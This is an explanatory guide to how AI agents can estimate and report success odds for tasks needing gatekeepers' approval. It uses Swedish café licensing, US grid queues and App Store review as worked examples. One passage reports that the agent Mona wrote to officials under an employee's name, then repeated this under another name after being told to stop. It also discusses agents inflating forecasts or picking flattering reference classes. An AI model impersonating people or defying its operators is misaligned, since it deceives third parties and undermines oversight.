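# How AI agents should estimate and report the odds of tasks that need other people's approval

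## What it means to estimate a task that others must approve

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that acts towards a goal someone has given it. It searches the web, writes and runs code, fills in forms, sends e-mail and sometimes spends money. Many goals also need other people's approval. For example, an agent can correctly complete all the paperwork for a person who wants to open a café, but the café cannot open if the city refuses the licence. Before putting money into the plan, that person will want to know how likely it is to work. The answer depends on both how well the agent will do its job and what the outsiders will decide, which the agent cannot control.

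The *principal* is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts and who uses its estimate to make decisions. A *gatekeeper* is an outside person or body whose consent the task needs and whom neither the agent nor the principal controls. An *approval* is one gatekeeper's consent to one application. *The agent's own part* is the work it must do correctly whatever the gatekeepers decide. In an invented example, a café needs four approvals, including one from the city's licensing office. The office is a gatekeeper, and preparing a complete application is the agent's own part. The principal must decide whether to start buying equipment before the office answers. People already give agents this kind of work. Euronews (2026) reported on a Stockholm café for which the company Andon Labs says its AI agent, Mona, secured the permits.

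### How such a task differs from a coding benchmark

Much of the evidence on what agents can do comes from benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with fixed scoring. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon" for each model, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, lists how its tasks differ from real work. Code scores every task automatically. No task involves other autonomous agents, few carry a penalty for a single mistake, and the surroundings mostly stay the same unless the agent changes them. A licence application differs in all these ways, because an official judges it, the rules may change while it is pending, and one missing document can delay it by weeks.

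METR found that models scored lower on "messier" tasks but improved at a similar pace. This helps in judging the agent's own part, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the people who must approve the work, because none of the tasks involved a back-and-forth with a human, as METR (2026) acknowledged in a note on the measure's limits. In the same note, METR warned against reading a time horizon as the length of time an AI can work independently.

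Software projects keep good records of what happens when people must accept an agent's work. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which the project's maintainers can merge, close without merging, or leave open. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, looked at 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had written for popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of these, 71.5% had been merged, 21.6% had been closed without a merge, and 6.9% were still open. Dropping the open cases gives an approval rate of 76.8% (71.5 out of 93.1), and counting them as failures gives 71.5%. The higher figure covers only decided pull requests, so a principal with a deadline who hears it will expect too much.

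A pull request may also close without anyone having properly considered it. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of 600 unmerged pull requests, 38 of which had since become inaccessible. In 228 cases, no human had meaningfully engaged with the proposal before it closed. In another 142, the same work already existed in a different pull request. The researchers attributed only 133 to faults in the code, mostly failed automatic tests. An agent therefore cannot read every failure as a judgement on quality, though the 228 may still have been poor work, since a maintainer can glance at a poor proposal without leaving any record of having done so.

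Power plants show the same pattern over a much longer period. A US developer who wants to connect a plant to the grid must file a request. Of the generating capacity in requests from 2000 to 2020, 13% had come online by the end of 2025 and 75% had been withdrawn, according to the American Public Power Association. About 12% was therefore neither built nor withdrawn at least five years after the request. Applicants withdraw their own requests, so a forecaster who counted only refusals would miss most of the failures. Even after signing a connection agreement, more than 40% of applicants withdraw. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025), a survey of these requests, has a withdrawal year for only 51% of the withdrawn ones.

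Feedback is also slow. A coding agent can run a test and know in seconds whether it passed, whereas a gatekeeper takes weeks or months to answer. Swedish law gives a municipality four months from the day an application is complete to decide on a licence to serve alcohol. The municipality Uppsala kommun notes in its guidelines that an investigation can add up to four more months, and sets itself a maximum of eight weeks for permanent licences. In Gothenburg, a proposal put to the city would guarantee a decision in six weeks (Göteborgs Stad, 2026). It helps to separate *working time*, when the agent is acting, from *waiting time*, the calendar time a gatekeeper takes to decide. The agent might complete the form in an afternoon, but if each answer then takes eight weeks and it applies for one licence at a time, it will see only about six outcomes a year, too few to learn much from.

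### What the principal may want to know

A principal who asks "How likely is it to work?" may want the chance that the task ever succeeds, the chance that it succeeds by a certain date, the spread of possible finishing dates, or the cost.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Kahneman describes a case where the answers differed widely. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgement and decision-making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. Fox estimated that about 40% had never finished. He could recall none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten, and Kahneman's team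 ended up taking eight.

The team's guesses all concerned the date, and took it for granted that there would be one. Fox's answer holds two separate estimates: a 60% chance of finishing at all, and a range of seven to ten years for teams that do finish. The chance of success by a date *t* follows from them:

P(success by *t*) = P(ever succeeds) × P(done by *t*, given that it succeeds)

Fox's figures give a 0% chance (0.6 × 0) of finishing within five years and a 60% chance (0.6 × 1) of finishing within ten. If half the successful teams had finished by year eight (an assumption, since Fox gave only the range), the chance of finishing within eight years would be 30% (0.6 × 0.5).

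Plotted against time, this product gives the distribution of finishing dates. In the textbook case the curve levels off at 60% because the other 40% of teams never finish. An average finishing date therefore exists only for the teams that finish, and an agent that reports "about eight years" has left out the rest.

Money and time need their own estimates because they are spent whether or not anyone approves the task. If the licensing office turns an applicant down, the applicant has still paid the fee and may have paid rent while waiting. The principal therefore needs to know how much money and time a failed attempt would take, as well as a successful one. Kahneman writes that nobody on his team would have chosen six more years of work with a 40% chance of failure, but they carried on, and the finished textbook went unused.

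### The case and its class

Fox had known about the other teams all along, yet his private guess had matched everyone else's. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) offers an explanation. A forecaster can have information about both the particular case and how similar cases turned out. People rely on the details of the particular case, even when these are scanty and unreliable, and give too little weight to the record of similar cases.

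Taking the *inside view* means judging a case by its own details, while taking the *outside view* means judging it by how similar past cases ended. Those past cases are the *reference class*, and the share of them that ended in a given way is the *base rate*. For the café's licence, an agent taking the inside view would consider the premises, how complete the application is and perhaps how friendly the official sounded on the phone. An agent taking the outside view would look at the share of similar applications the office has granted.

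Kahneman and Tversky coined the term *planning fallacy* for the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, even after long experience of similar projects running late. They blamed the inside view, in which people estimate by going through the plan step by step. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs, the weather holds, and so on. Each disturbance is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial, and people who take the inside view rarely give that chance enough weight. Wishful thinking plays some part, though Kahneman and Tversky note that the error is frequent even when underestimates are penalized.

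In 2003, Dan Lovallo and Kahneman extended the planning fallacy to include underestimating costs and risks and overestimating benefits, as Flyvbjerg (2006) recounts in *From Nobel Prize to project management*. In Flyvbjerg's data on transport projects, rail construction cost on average 44.7% more than forecast. He adds that some forecasters deliberately underestimate costs to get projects funded, which calls for different remedies than honest optimism does. A principal reading an agent's estimate might consider both possibilities.

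The textbook story is weak evidence for the outside view, because Fox was working from memory and Kahneman calls the accuracy of his forecast a fluke. A better and more general argument is that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and can reveal that an inside-view forecast is far off. *Reference-class forecasting* is based on this idea. It starts from the recorded outcomes of comparable past cases, then looks at the details of the present one.

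The details of a case should still affect the estimate. Kahneman and Tversky imagine an editor who finds a manuscript more impressive than 95% of others, and so predicts sales in the top 5%. That would be right only if first impressions predicted sales perfectly. If they predicted nothing, the editor should forecast average sales for every book. Otherwise, the forecast should fall between the average and what the impression suggests, and closer to the average the less accurately impressions have predicted sales in the past.

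### Telling a good estimate from a bad one

A single outcome can't show that a forecast of 70% was wrong, so forecasts have to be checked as a series. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that things given 70% happen about 70% of the time. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases that succeed than to cases that fail. *Overconfidence* is the amount by which the mean stated probability of success exceeds the actual success rate. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would pass.

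The *Brier score* reflects all of these at once. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaged over cases. Lower scores are better. Suppose three forecasters, Anna, Ben and Clara, each judge the same five applications, and the gatekeeper approves three of them.

| Application | Outcome | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
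| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Brier score | | 0.188 | 0.240 | 0.292 |

Anna's squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.04. They add up to 0.94, and a fifth of that is 0.188.

Ben forecasts the base rate of 60% for every application, so he is perfectly calibrated. But a principal who could pursue only one of the five would learn nothing from him about which to choose. The AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly picked success received a higher forecast than a randomly picked failure, with ties counting half. Ben's is 0.5, the same as guessing. Anna gives the success the higher forecast in five of the six possible pairs, so hers is 0.83.

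Clara ranks the applications perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but has the worst Brier score. Her mean forecast is 0.90 and the success rate is 0.60, so she is overconfident by 0.30. A principal could trust her ranking and still lose a good deal of money by relying on her probabilities. Anna's mean forecast matches the success rate, but establishing that she is calibrated would take many forecasts near each level, and she has only five, all at different levels.

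The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked through ten forecasts of rain that scored 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. (Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice those from the version above.) Using a slightly wrong base rate of 20% would have raised the score only to 0.44, so small errors in an agent's records may do little harm. Brier also recognized the problem that Ben illustrates: good agreement between forecasts and frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, and the most useful ones are generally near 0 or 1.

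He wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they believed. A little algebra shows that this one qualifies. If a forecaster believes the chance of success is *p* but states *q*, the score to expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term on the right is zero only when *q* equals *p*. An agent that believes the chance is 60% but reports 90% to please its principal should expect a score of 0.33, instead of the 0.24 it would expect if it reported 60%. The other term, *p*(1 − *p*), does not depend on what the agent reports, and is largest when *p* is 0.5. An agent that handles only routine permits will therefore tend to score better than one that applies for competitive grants, even if it is no better at forecasting. A fair comparison of two agents needs the same set of applications.

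## Defining success and listing the approvals it needs

A Brier score needs an outcome of 1 or 0, and people can easily disagree afterwards about which it was. Andon Labs, the company behind the Stockholm café, also opened a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna forecast a profit in three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Nobody could score the forecast in that form, because it might mean that sales exceed costs in the third month, or that the shop has by then earned back everything it spent on opening. It is also unclear whether the cost of running Luna counts. That cost alone could determine whether the Stockholm café makes a profit, because on many days the bill for the AI model matches or exceeds the day's revenue, as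 Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

The agent should therefore begin by writing down an outcome that a third party could check without asking what the words meant. "The café is a success" is too vague, but a visit and a look at the licence would settle whether "on 1 September the café at this address is open to paying customers and holds a licence to serve alcohol". The wording can determine whether a forecast comes true. The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026 and was still running in November, but it had not made a profit and had fewer than ten purchases on most days. The outcome is therefore 1 for the forecast "the café will open" and 0 for "the café will make money by November".

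The definition also needs a deadline, as Kahneman's textbook project showed. It needs a budget too, because an approval is of little use to a principal who has already run out of money. The Stockholm café had less than $5,000 of its original budget left in May, about a month after it opened, according to the Associated Press report in Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026).

Forecasters more often forget to state how much effort they are assuming. Suppose an office approves 50 of every 100 applications as they stand, refuses 20 and returns 30 for revision, and 24 of those 30 succeed the second time. An agent that gives up after one attempt has a 50% chance, and one that revises has a 74% chance. If a revision takes eight weeks and the deadline is six weeks away, the chance is 50% even for an agent willing to revise. Human help is part of the effort too. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs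 a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a woman from Andon Labs who lives near the café and handles the till and the technical side. An estimate that assumes such help will be wrong for a principal who has nobody to send.

Some approvals are only partial. The city of Malmö's 2025 guidance on alcohol licences gives 11:00 to 01:00 as the normal serving hours for restaurants, but allows outdoor serving in a courtyard with neighbours only until 22:00. A bar that depends on late outdoor trade could get its licence and still fail. The definition of success should state the least that the principal would accept.

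### A checklist for each approval

Once the outcome is fixed, the agent can list the approvals that outcome requires. For a café in Sweden, a first draft can come from the *Checklist for starting a restaurant, cafe, food truck or other food service* on Verksamt, an official website where business owners fill in what they plan to do and get a summary of the permits they need. Serving alcohol, selling tobacco, playing music, putting out tables, hanging a sign, installing cameras and rebuilding the premises each call for different steps. Dropping one of these from the plan may mean one fewer approval to get, so a principal who sees the list might prefer a smaller café with better odds.

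For every approval on the list, the agent should record the answers to six questions:

- Who decides?
- What criteria does the gatekeeper apply, and since when?
- How much discretion does the gatekeeper have?
- What must come first?
- Can the applicant revise and resubmit, and at what cost?
- Is there another legitimate route to the same result?

The criteria need a date because they change. Until 1 June 2026, to get a permanent licence to serve alcohol, a Swedish restaurant needed its own kitchen and had to be able to offer hot food or a certain range of dishes. Parliament removed both requirements, as Verksamt's *Food service requirement abolished* explains. An agent using the old rules in July might have told the owner of a bar without a kitchen that the plan was hopeless. Refusals from before the change are also a poorer guide to the odds of approval.

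The more discretion a gatekeeper has, the less an agent can conclude from having met the published criteria, and the more it needs to know about that gatekeeper's past decisions. If an office must register any applicant who submits a complete form, most of the risk is that the agent will fail to submit one. But a landlord may turn down a perfect proposal because another tenant offered more rent, or for no stated reason.

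Some approvals depend on others. For a temporary alcohol licence of more than one day, Malmö stad required applicants in 2025 to attach a lease, a drawing of the premises and the decision registering their food business. An applicant could not complete the alcohol application until a landlord and a food authority had agreed. If the landlord refuses, the other applications may be useless, so it makes sense to ask the landlord first.

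The number of realistic attempts depends on the cost of resubmitting. Malmö stad charged SEK 10,000 to apply for a permanent licence. If a second application requires a second fee, the principal should decide in advance whether to pay it, and the agent should not assume they will.

An alternative route is worth counting only if it leads to the outcome in the definition. A temporary licence for a private party would not help an owner who wants to sell wine every evening. Moving to different premises might help, unless the definition names the address.

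### What happened with Mona

Mona, the agent in the Stockholm café, runs on Google's Gemini model. Its loose instructions were to run the café profitably and work out the details. Andon Labs described what happened in a post of 4 May 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. Many readers learned of the story through reports and a blog entry of the same title by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The post is the company's own account of a single café and gives no tally of how much people helped, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

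Andon Labs signed the lease and sent it to Mona, which turned it into a prioritized list of tasks. The critical ones included registering the food business, getting the landlord's approvals and paying a $13,000 deposit by a deadline, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The list was a sensible start because a missed registration could have undone the rest of the work. The Swedish Food Agency requires a café to register before it opens or face sanctions, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*. The café got its registration and a permit for outdoor seating.

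Proving identity was harder. Fortune's *Why going cashless has turned Sweden from one of the safest countries* (2024) reports that nearly all Swedish adults use BankID, an electronic ID confirmed with a code, a fingerprint or a face scan, for purposes that include filing tax returns. Mona is not a person and could not identify itself this way, so it could use online services that required BankID only if a human logged in.

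Mona could apply to the police for the outdoor seating permit itself, because that service did not require BankID. It included a sketch of the seating that it had generated without having seen the street. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona later obtained the permit. This counts as a success only if the definition allows a revision.

Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing department under an Andon Labs employee's name, reasoning that officials would answer a human name faster. After the company told it to stop, Mona did the same under another employee's name, PYMNTS reports.

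There appears to be no published forecast by Mona for any of these approvals, so we don't know whether the agent expected the police to return its sketch or how likely it thought the alcohol licence was. Luna's three-month forecast is the closest example from an Andon Labs agent, but it was about profit. Recording a probability for each application before sending it would have taken almost no effort, and would have made the café useful evidence on forecasting as well as management.

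### What such lists tend to miss

Leaving an approval off the list has the same effect on the estimate as giving it a 100% chance. Suppose the listed approvals have a 50% chance of all coming through, and an overlooked one would follow in 80% of those cases. The agent reports 50%, but the true chance is 40%. An omission can only make the estimate too high, so the agent should look hard for missing approvals.

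Proof of identity is easy to overlook because people who have used BankID for years hardly notice logging in, but it can stop an agent from going any further. Beside each application, the agent should note who will log in and who will sign, then check that those people are willing and available. A paper form may avoid the login, and Malmö accepted alcohol applications on paper as well as online. Either way, the city also required an authorised signatory, someone with the legal power to sign for the company.

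The signature raises the larger question of who answers for the business if something goes wrong. In an Associated Press report carried by Daily Sabah, a professor at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm asked who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. Someone has to accept that responsibility, and they may reasonably refuse if an agent they cannot supervise will order the food. If that person is the principal, the agent can ask them, but if it is an outside manager or business partner, their consent is one more approval the task needs.

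An agent that knows a site only from documents may also not realize which facts it lacks. A lease might give the floor area but leave out the lamp post where two of the tables would go. Mona's invented sketch is one example of this problem. Nextgov/FCW reports that Mona made a similar mistake with a supplier, booking a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday although the driver had no door code or key. The gap is easy to fix if someone visits with a tape measure and a camera before the agent draws anything. Until then, the agent should treat its drawing as unfinished, however convincing it looks.

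Other gatekeepers appear only after work begins. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, said in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) that the café drew the attention of Sweden's labour protection authorities and passed their inspection. A list of permits would not include this kind of inspection, because nobody applies for it, but a bad result could still have forced changes. Official checklists help less here because they are written for ordinary cafés rather than one managed by an AI. The agent can ask each office it contacts who else will need to agree, look at what delayed similar businesses, and leave some probability for gatekeepers it has not found.

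### Routes that must not count

Writing to officials under an employee's name is impersonation and not a legitimate way to get an approval, so an agent must leave out of its estimate any chance of success that depends on it. Suppose Mona had believed that an honest application had a 50% chance of getting a licence by the deadline, and that using an employee's name would raise this to 60% by getting faster replies. The correct figure to report would have been 50%. The other ten points depend on a plan that the principal should not carry out, and a principal who saw only "60%" could not tell that the figure included them.

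An employee can do the same thing honestly by agreeing to handle the correspondence, reading each message and sending it in their own name. If officials do answer people faster, this speeds up the application just as much, and the agent can include that in its estimate. The employee's time counts toward the effort that the definition assumes.

Willison's objection is more basic than the false names. He considers it unethical to run an experiment that takes up the time of people who never agreed to take part, such as the police officers and suppliers who dealt with Mona's mistakes. He wants human operators to stay involved whenever an agent's action affects other people. Andon Labs describes the café as a controlled environment for finding out how agents fail before they operate without oversight, and says that it formally employs everyone who works there. Formal employment protects the baristas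 but not an official who is sent a drawing of a street that the applicant has never seen.

An agent can produce a new drawing in seconds, while the official needs as long as ever to read it. People submit bad drawings too, and sending them back is part of the official's job, but a person has usually spent an evening on a bad plan, which limits how many they send. A supplier can charge for the extra work or drop the customer, but a licensing office generally has to deal with whoever applies. Willison's remedy seems right for applications in particular, because they are few and a mistake in one can cause weeks of delay. A person who checked Mona's sketch against the street would have spared the police a round of revision and probably brought the permit forward. Because each resubmission takes up an official's time, an agent also should not raise its odds by planning to resubmit until someone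 gives in, even where the rules set no limit on attempts.

### An invented café

The following example is invented, and its rules are simpler than those of any real city. A principal wants to open a café that serves wine in the evening and has tables on the pavement. She has found premises and asks an agent to handle the applications. Together they write this definition of success:

*Within 26 weeks of today, the café at this address is open to paying customers and holds all four approvals, with permission to serve alcohol outdoors until at least 22:00. Spending before opening is no more than €40,000. The agent may revise each application once. The principal will log in, sign, measure the pavement and check every application before it goes out.*

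A third party could use the decision letters, the receipts and a visit to check whether each part of this definition was met. The agent then fills in the checklist.

| | Landlord's consent | Food registration | Outdoor seating permit | Alcohol licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Owner of the building | City food office | Police | City licensing office |
| Criteria | The owner's own interests | Complete form, suitable premises | Room for pedestrians, accurate drawing, effect on neighbours | Applicant's record and finances, effect on neighbours |
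| Discretion | Complete | Little | Some | Considerable |
| What must come first | Nothing | Landlord's consent | Landlord's consent | Landlord's consent, food registration |
| Resubmission | If the owner is willing | Yes, free | Yes, free | Yes, for a new fee |
| Other route | None at this address | None | None | None; temporary licences cover single events |

The principal could legally open and sell coffee indoors with only the landlord's consent and the food registration. Under the definition above, that counts as a 0 because the café wouldn't serve wine. She might want that option if the licensing office turned her down, but it is a different outcome with different income, so the agent should estimate it separately.

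The alcohol application has to wait for two other answers, so the licensing office will probably be the last to decide.

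## Finding out how often each gatekeeper says yes

To estimate the chance of an alcohol licence in the café example, the agent needs a list of past applications that includes the failed ones. Even if every bar on the principal's street has a licence, she can't infer her own odds from that, because the applicants whom the office turned down have no bars for her to see.

Reference-class forecasting is a procedure for using such a list. Flyvbjerg divides it into three steps and adds a rule about when a forecaster may depart from the result. For the alcohol licence, an agent would do the following:

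1. Choose the class, such as applications for permanent licences that new restaurants sent to this office in the past three years. It should be broad enough to give a meaningful rate and narrow enough to be comparable. The agent should settle on it before looking at any approval rates, or it may keep trying classes until one gives a pleasing answer.
2. Collect the outcome of every application in the class, including those that applicants withdrew and those still pending. The café's definition of success allows one revision, so an application that the office returned once and then approved counts as a success.
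3. Place the café within the class. If the agent knows nothing that sets the café apart, its forecast is the class's approval rate.
4. Adjust only on evidence. A complete application is no reason to go higher if most others in the class were complete too. An objection from the neighbours is a reason to go lower if the office has refused more of the applications that drew one.

Asking people about other cases can make them more realistic. Flyvbjerg describes a group of new college students who expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. A second group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores. They rated their prospects 20% lower, but were still overconfident. A developer can prompt a language model with the same kind of question.

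### From Edinburgh's tram to the first tests

Kahneman and Tversky described the idea in the 1970s, but planners first used it on a real project in 2004. The UK's Department for Transport had appointed Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi to work out how much planners should add to their cost estimates. They grouped past projects into classes, including 172 roads and 46 railways, and looked at how far each had gone over its estimate. A rail planner would have to add 40% for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

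That October, the engineering firm Ove Arup applied these figures to Edinburgh's Tram Line 2, which it was reviewing for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The tram's promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, making about £320 million. Arup calculated that the budget would need to be £357 million (255 × 1.40) for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million (255 × 1.57) for an 80% chance. The department allowed a smaller addition if the promoters had strong evidence that they had reduced the risks, but Arup thought their case for one was weak.

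The tram example shows how the method works but doesn't test its accuracy, because Flyvbjerg wrote before the final cost was known. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compares the method with two common alternatives on real project data. One is Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model of the project many times with costs and durations drawn from assumed ranges. The other is earned value management, which projects the final result from spending and progress so far. Reference-class forecasting gave the most accurate forecasts of both cost and time.

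*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 articles, describes the study's design in more detail. Batselier and Vanhoucke used data from a single construction project and built four reference classes for it, ranging from construction projects in general to office finishing works. They scored each method on accuracy, stability, and accuracy at different stages of the project. Reference-class forecasting did best on all three, but only when the past projects were similar enough to the one at hand. Its advantage in stability was almost guaranteed, because its forecast is fixed before work begins, while the others change with each progress report. One project is also very little evidence, though the same researchers later got similar results with 23.

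Other tests in the review had more mixed results. For 420 public buildings in Turkey, reference-class forecasting was the most accurate method before the design stage, but two statistical methods were more accurate once detailed designs existed. The method added little for Icelandic transport projects because their forecasts were already good. A long study of one Danish megaproject found no improvement in its cost estimates.

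All of these tests were about cost or time, not official approval, so they only indirectly support using approval rates. The method may work better for approvals, because a licensing office decides the same kind of case repeatedly, while a megaproject may have few real precedents.

Critics have mostly questioned the choice of reference class. A class that is too broad mixes cases that have little in common, and one that is too narrow has too few cases to give a reliable rate. For *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations* (2021), Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam interviewed 76 project managers to find out what makes projects similar. Cantarelli and colleagues report that when the three researchers matched 52 projects on more properties, accuracy rose, but the classes shrank and the results became less reliable. Some projects have no true class. Nobody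 has built a fusion power plant, so one group of researchers proposed comparing one with projects of similar novelty and complexity.

Defenders have responded with better ways to build and use a reference class. Some give more weight to the most similar cases, and others replace the forecaster's sense of similarity with a formula. Several use Bayesian statistics to combine the class with details of the case. In one simulation, the combination produced less error than either source alone. These methods make better use of the data, but someone still has to decide which similarities matter.

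Researchers disagree about why projects overrun. Some blame complexity and honest error rather than optimism, and point out that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. This dispute matters little for approvals, because the approval rate is useful whether the agent's own guess would have been too high or too low. Manipulation is a bigger worry. Cantarelli and colleagues note that a sponsor who expects reviewers to add a fixed percentage can start from a lower estimate. To please its principal, an agent could similarly choose a reference class with a misleadingly high approval rate, so it should tell the principal which cases the class includes.

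### What the rate is a share of

Even after an agent has chosen a class, it can get very different rates depending on which total it divides by. The US grid-connection queue is a good example because its public data are detailed. According to Berkeley Lab, 13% of the capacity that developers requested from 2000 to 2019 was operating at the end of 2024, 77% had been withdrawn, and 10% was still active. The table below gives the 13% rate and six others calculated from Berkeley Lab's figures.

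| Starting total | Share operating at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| All capacity in the dataset, including requests made in 2024 | 7% |
| Capacity requested in 2000–2019 | 13% |
| The same, without active requests | 14% |
| Number of requests made in 2000–2019 | 19% |
| The same, without active requests | 21% |
| Connection agreements signed in 2000–2021 | 49% |
| The same, without active or suspended projects | 58% |

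The 7% is too low to use as a forecast because plants that applied in 2024 count as failures, though they have barely had time to start. Counting only requests made through 2019 gives each one at least five years. Dropping the active requests from a recent group still leaves the rate too low, because many developers withdraw early while successful plants take years to build, so the first outcomes are mostly failures. An agent can use older groups or, if it has dates, the waiting-time curves that statisticians use for unfinished cases.

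The share of capacity (13%) is lower than the share of requests (19%) because large plants have succeeded less often than small ones, and they count for more when the total is in gigawatts. A grid planner estimating how much power will arrive needs the share of capacity, while a developer with one modest solar farm should start from the share of requests.

None of these rates includes a deadline. The typical plant that opened in 2024 took 55 months from request to opening, up from 36 months in 2015 and 22 in 2008. Berkeley Lab had opening dates for only 72% of operating plants. A developer who needs power within four years should therefore expect less than half the 19% chance.

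The lab's 2026 edition, which adds another year of requests and outcomes, gives the same 13% for capacity. The American Public Power Association reported that, in the regions with data, the median wait was well over three years for a signed agreement and more than five years for an operating plant.

### Withdrawn, refused, approved and built

A grid operator seldom has to refuse anyone. It works out what new equipment a connection would need and tells the developer the cost, and developers who cannot afford it withdraw. Others withdraw for reasons unrelated to the operator. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)*, a post by the company that supplies the lab's data, links the heavy withdrawals of late 2025 partly to a change in US tax law. Large groups of projects in two regions also had to decide around then whether to continue. In 2024, California's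 operator made a whole batch of developers resubmit, and the lab counts those who did not as withdrawn.

An agent should find out why applicants withdrew before deciding how to count them. An applicant who gave up after an official warned of a refusal should count as a failure. If an applicant withdrew because the bank pulled out, and the agent's principal already has funding, the agent can reasonably leave that case out. Suppose an office received 100 applications, approved 60 and refused 15, and applicants withdrew the other 25. The approval rate is 60% if every withdrawal counts as a failure and 80% (60 out of 75) if none does. Reading ten of the withdrawn files might show which figure is closer.

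Approval does not guarantee completion either. Of the 3,805 connection agreements in the lab's data for 2000 to 2021, 49% had led to an operating plant by the end of 2024, and developers had withdrawn 36%. A developer with an agreement may still need land, permits, equipment, money to build and a buyer for the power. Solar plants that opened in California from 2018 on typically took more than four years to open after their agreements were signed, largely because of problems outside the connection process.

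An agent that confuses approval with completion can count the same obstacle twice. The 19% completion rate already includes developers who failed to get land or finance, so multiplying it by separate chances of getting land and finance would give a result that is far too low. The agent should instead multiply those chances by the share of requests that end in an agreement. That share is harder to find than the completion rate because Berkeley Lab does not know how far about 49% of requests got in the process.

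### A gatekeeper that decides within a day

Apple must approve every app before it appears in the App Store. Apple's *App Review*, a guide for developers, says that reviewers process 90% of submissions in less than 24 hours. The *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, Apple's latest, says that the company rejected 2,093,244 of the 9,100,620 submissions it reviewed, or 23%. With this many submissions, chance barely affects the rejection rate, but a developer could still misread it.

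The 9.1 million submissions include updates to existing apps, and a developer may submit the same app several times, so someone launching a first app should not assume a 77% chance of passing. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) splits the rejections into more than 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates, but doesn't give the same split for reviews. If 3 million of the submissions had been new apps (an invented figure), Apple would have rejected about 40% of new apps and 13% of updates.

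Many rejected developers fix the problem and resubmit. Apple approved 387,087 submissions after an earlier rejection, equal to 18% of the number rejected. An app that fails three times and then passes adds three rejections and one approval, so the share of rejected apps that were eventually approved may be well above 18%. Developers whose apps Apple had removed from the store filed 26,305 appeals, and Apple restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. An agent whose new app was rejected for crashing shouldn't use that 1.6% to estimate its odds, because most of the appeals concerned apps removed for fraud or illegality.

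The reasons for rejection can justify adjusting the estimate. Of the two million rejected submissions, 65% broke a rule in the "performance" section of Apple's guidelines, although Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) mentions the rejections in an account of how the company fights malicious activity. The performance section covers completeness, which accounts for more than 40% of unresolved issues and includes crashes, placeholder content and missing information. These are faults in the agent's own work. An agent that has tested the app on several devices and supplied a working demo account has some evidence that its odds are better than average.

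### Choosing between a narrow and a broad class

Suppose a developer wants to build a solar farm in Texas. Of the US capacity for which developers requested grid connections from 2000 to 2019, 13% was operating by the end of 2024, according to Berkeley Lab. The figure was 9% for solar and 22% for the main Texas grid. The project belongs to all three groups, but the solar rate is below the national rate and the Texas rate is above it.

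The best class here is solar farms in Texas. The lab publishes a file listing every request, so an agent can count them. If the agent had only the three published rates, it could make a rough estimate by converting them to odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are 0.149 for all capacity, 0.099 for solar and 0.282 for Texas. Solar's odds are 0.66 times the overall odds, and multiplying the Texas odds by the same factor gives 0.187, or a chance of about 16%. This assumes that solar does worse by the same factor in Texas as elsewhere, which may be false.

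A narrower class is worth using if there is a reason for its rate to differ. Texas is such a class because its grid operator lets plants connect without paying for wider network upgrades, then limits their output when lines are full. This policy affects every applicant there, including the solar developer. If an agent found that cafés with names beginning with M were approved more often, it should attribute the difference to chance.

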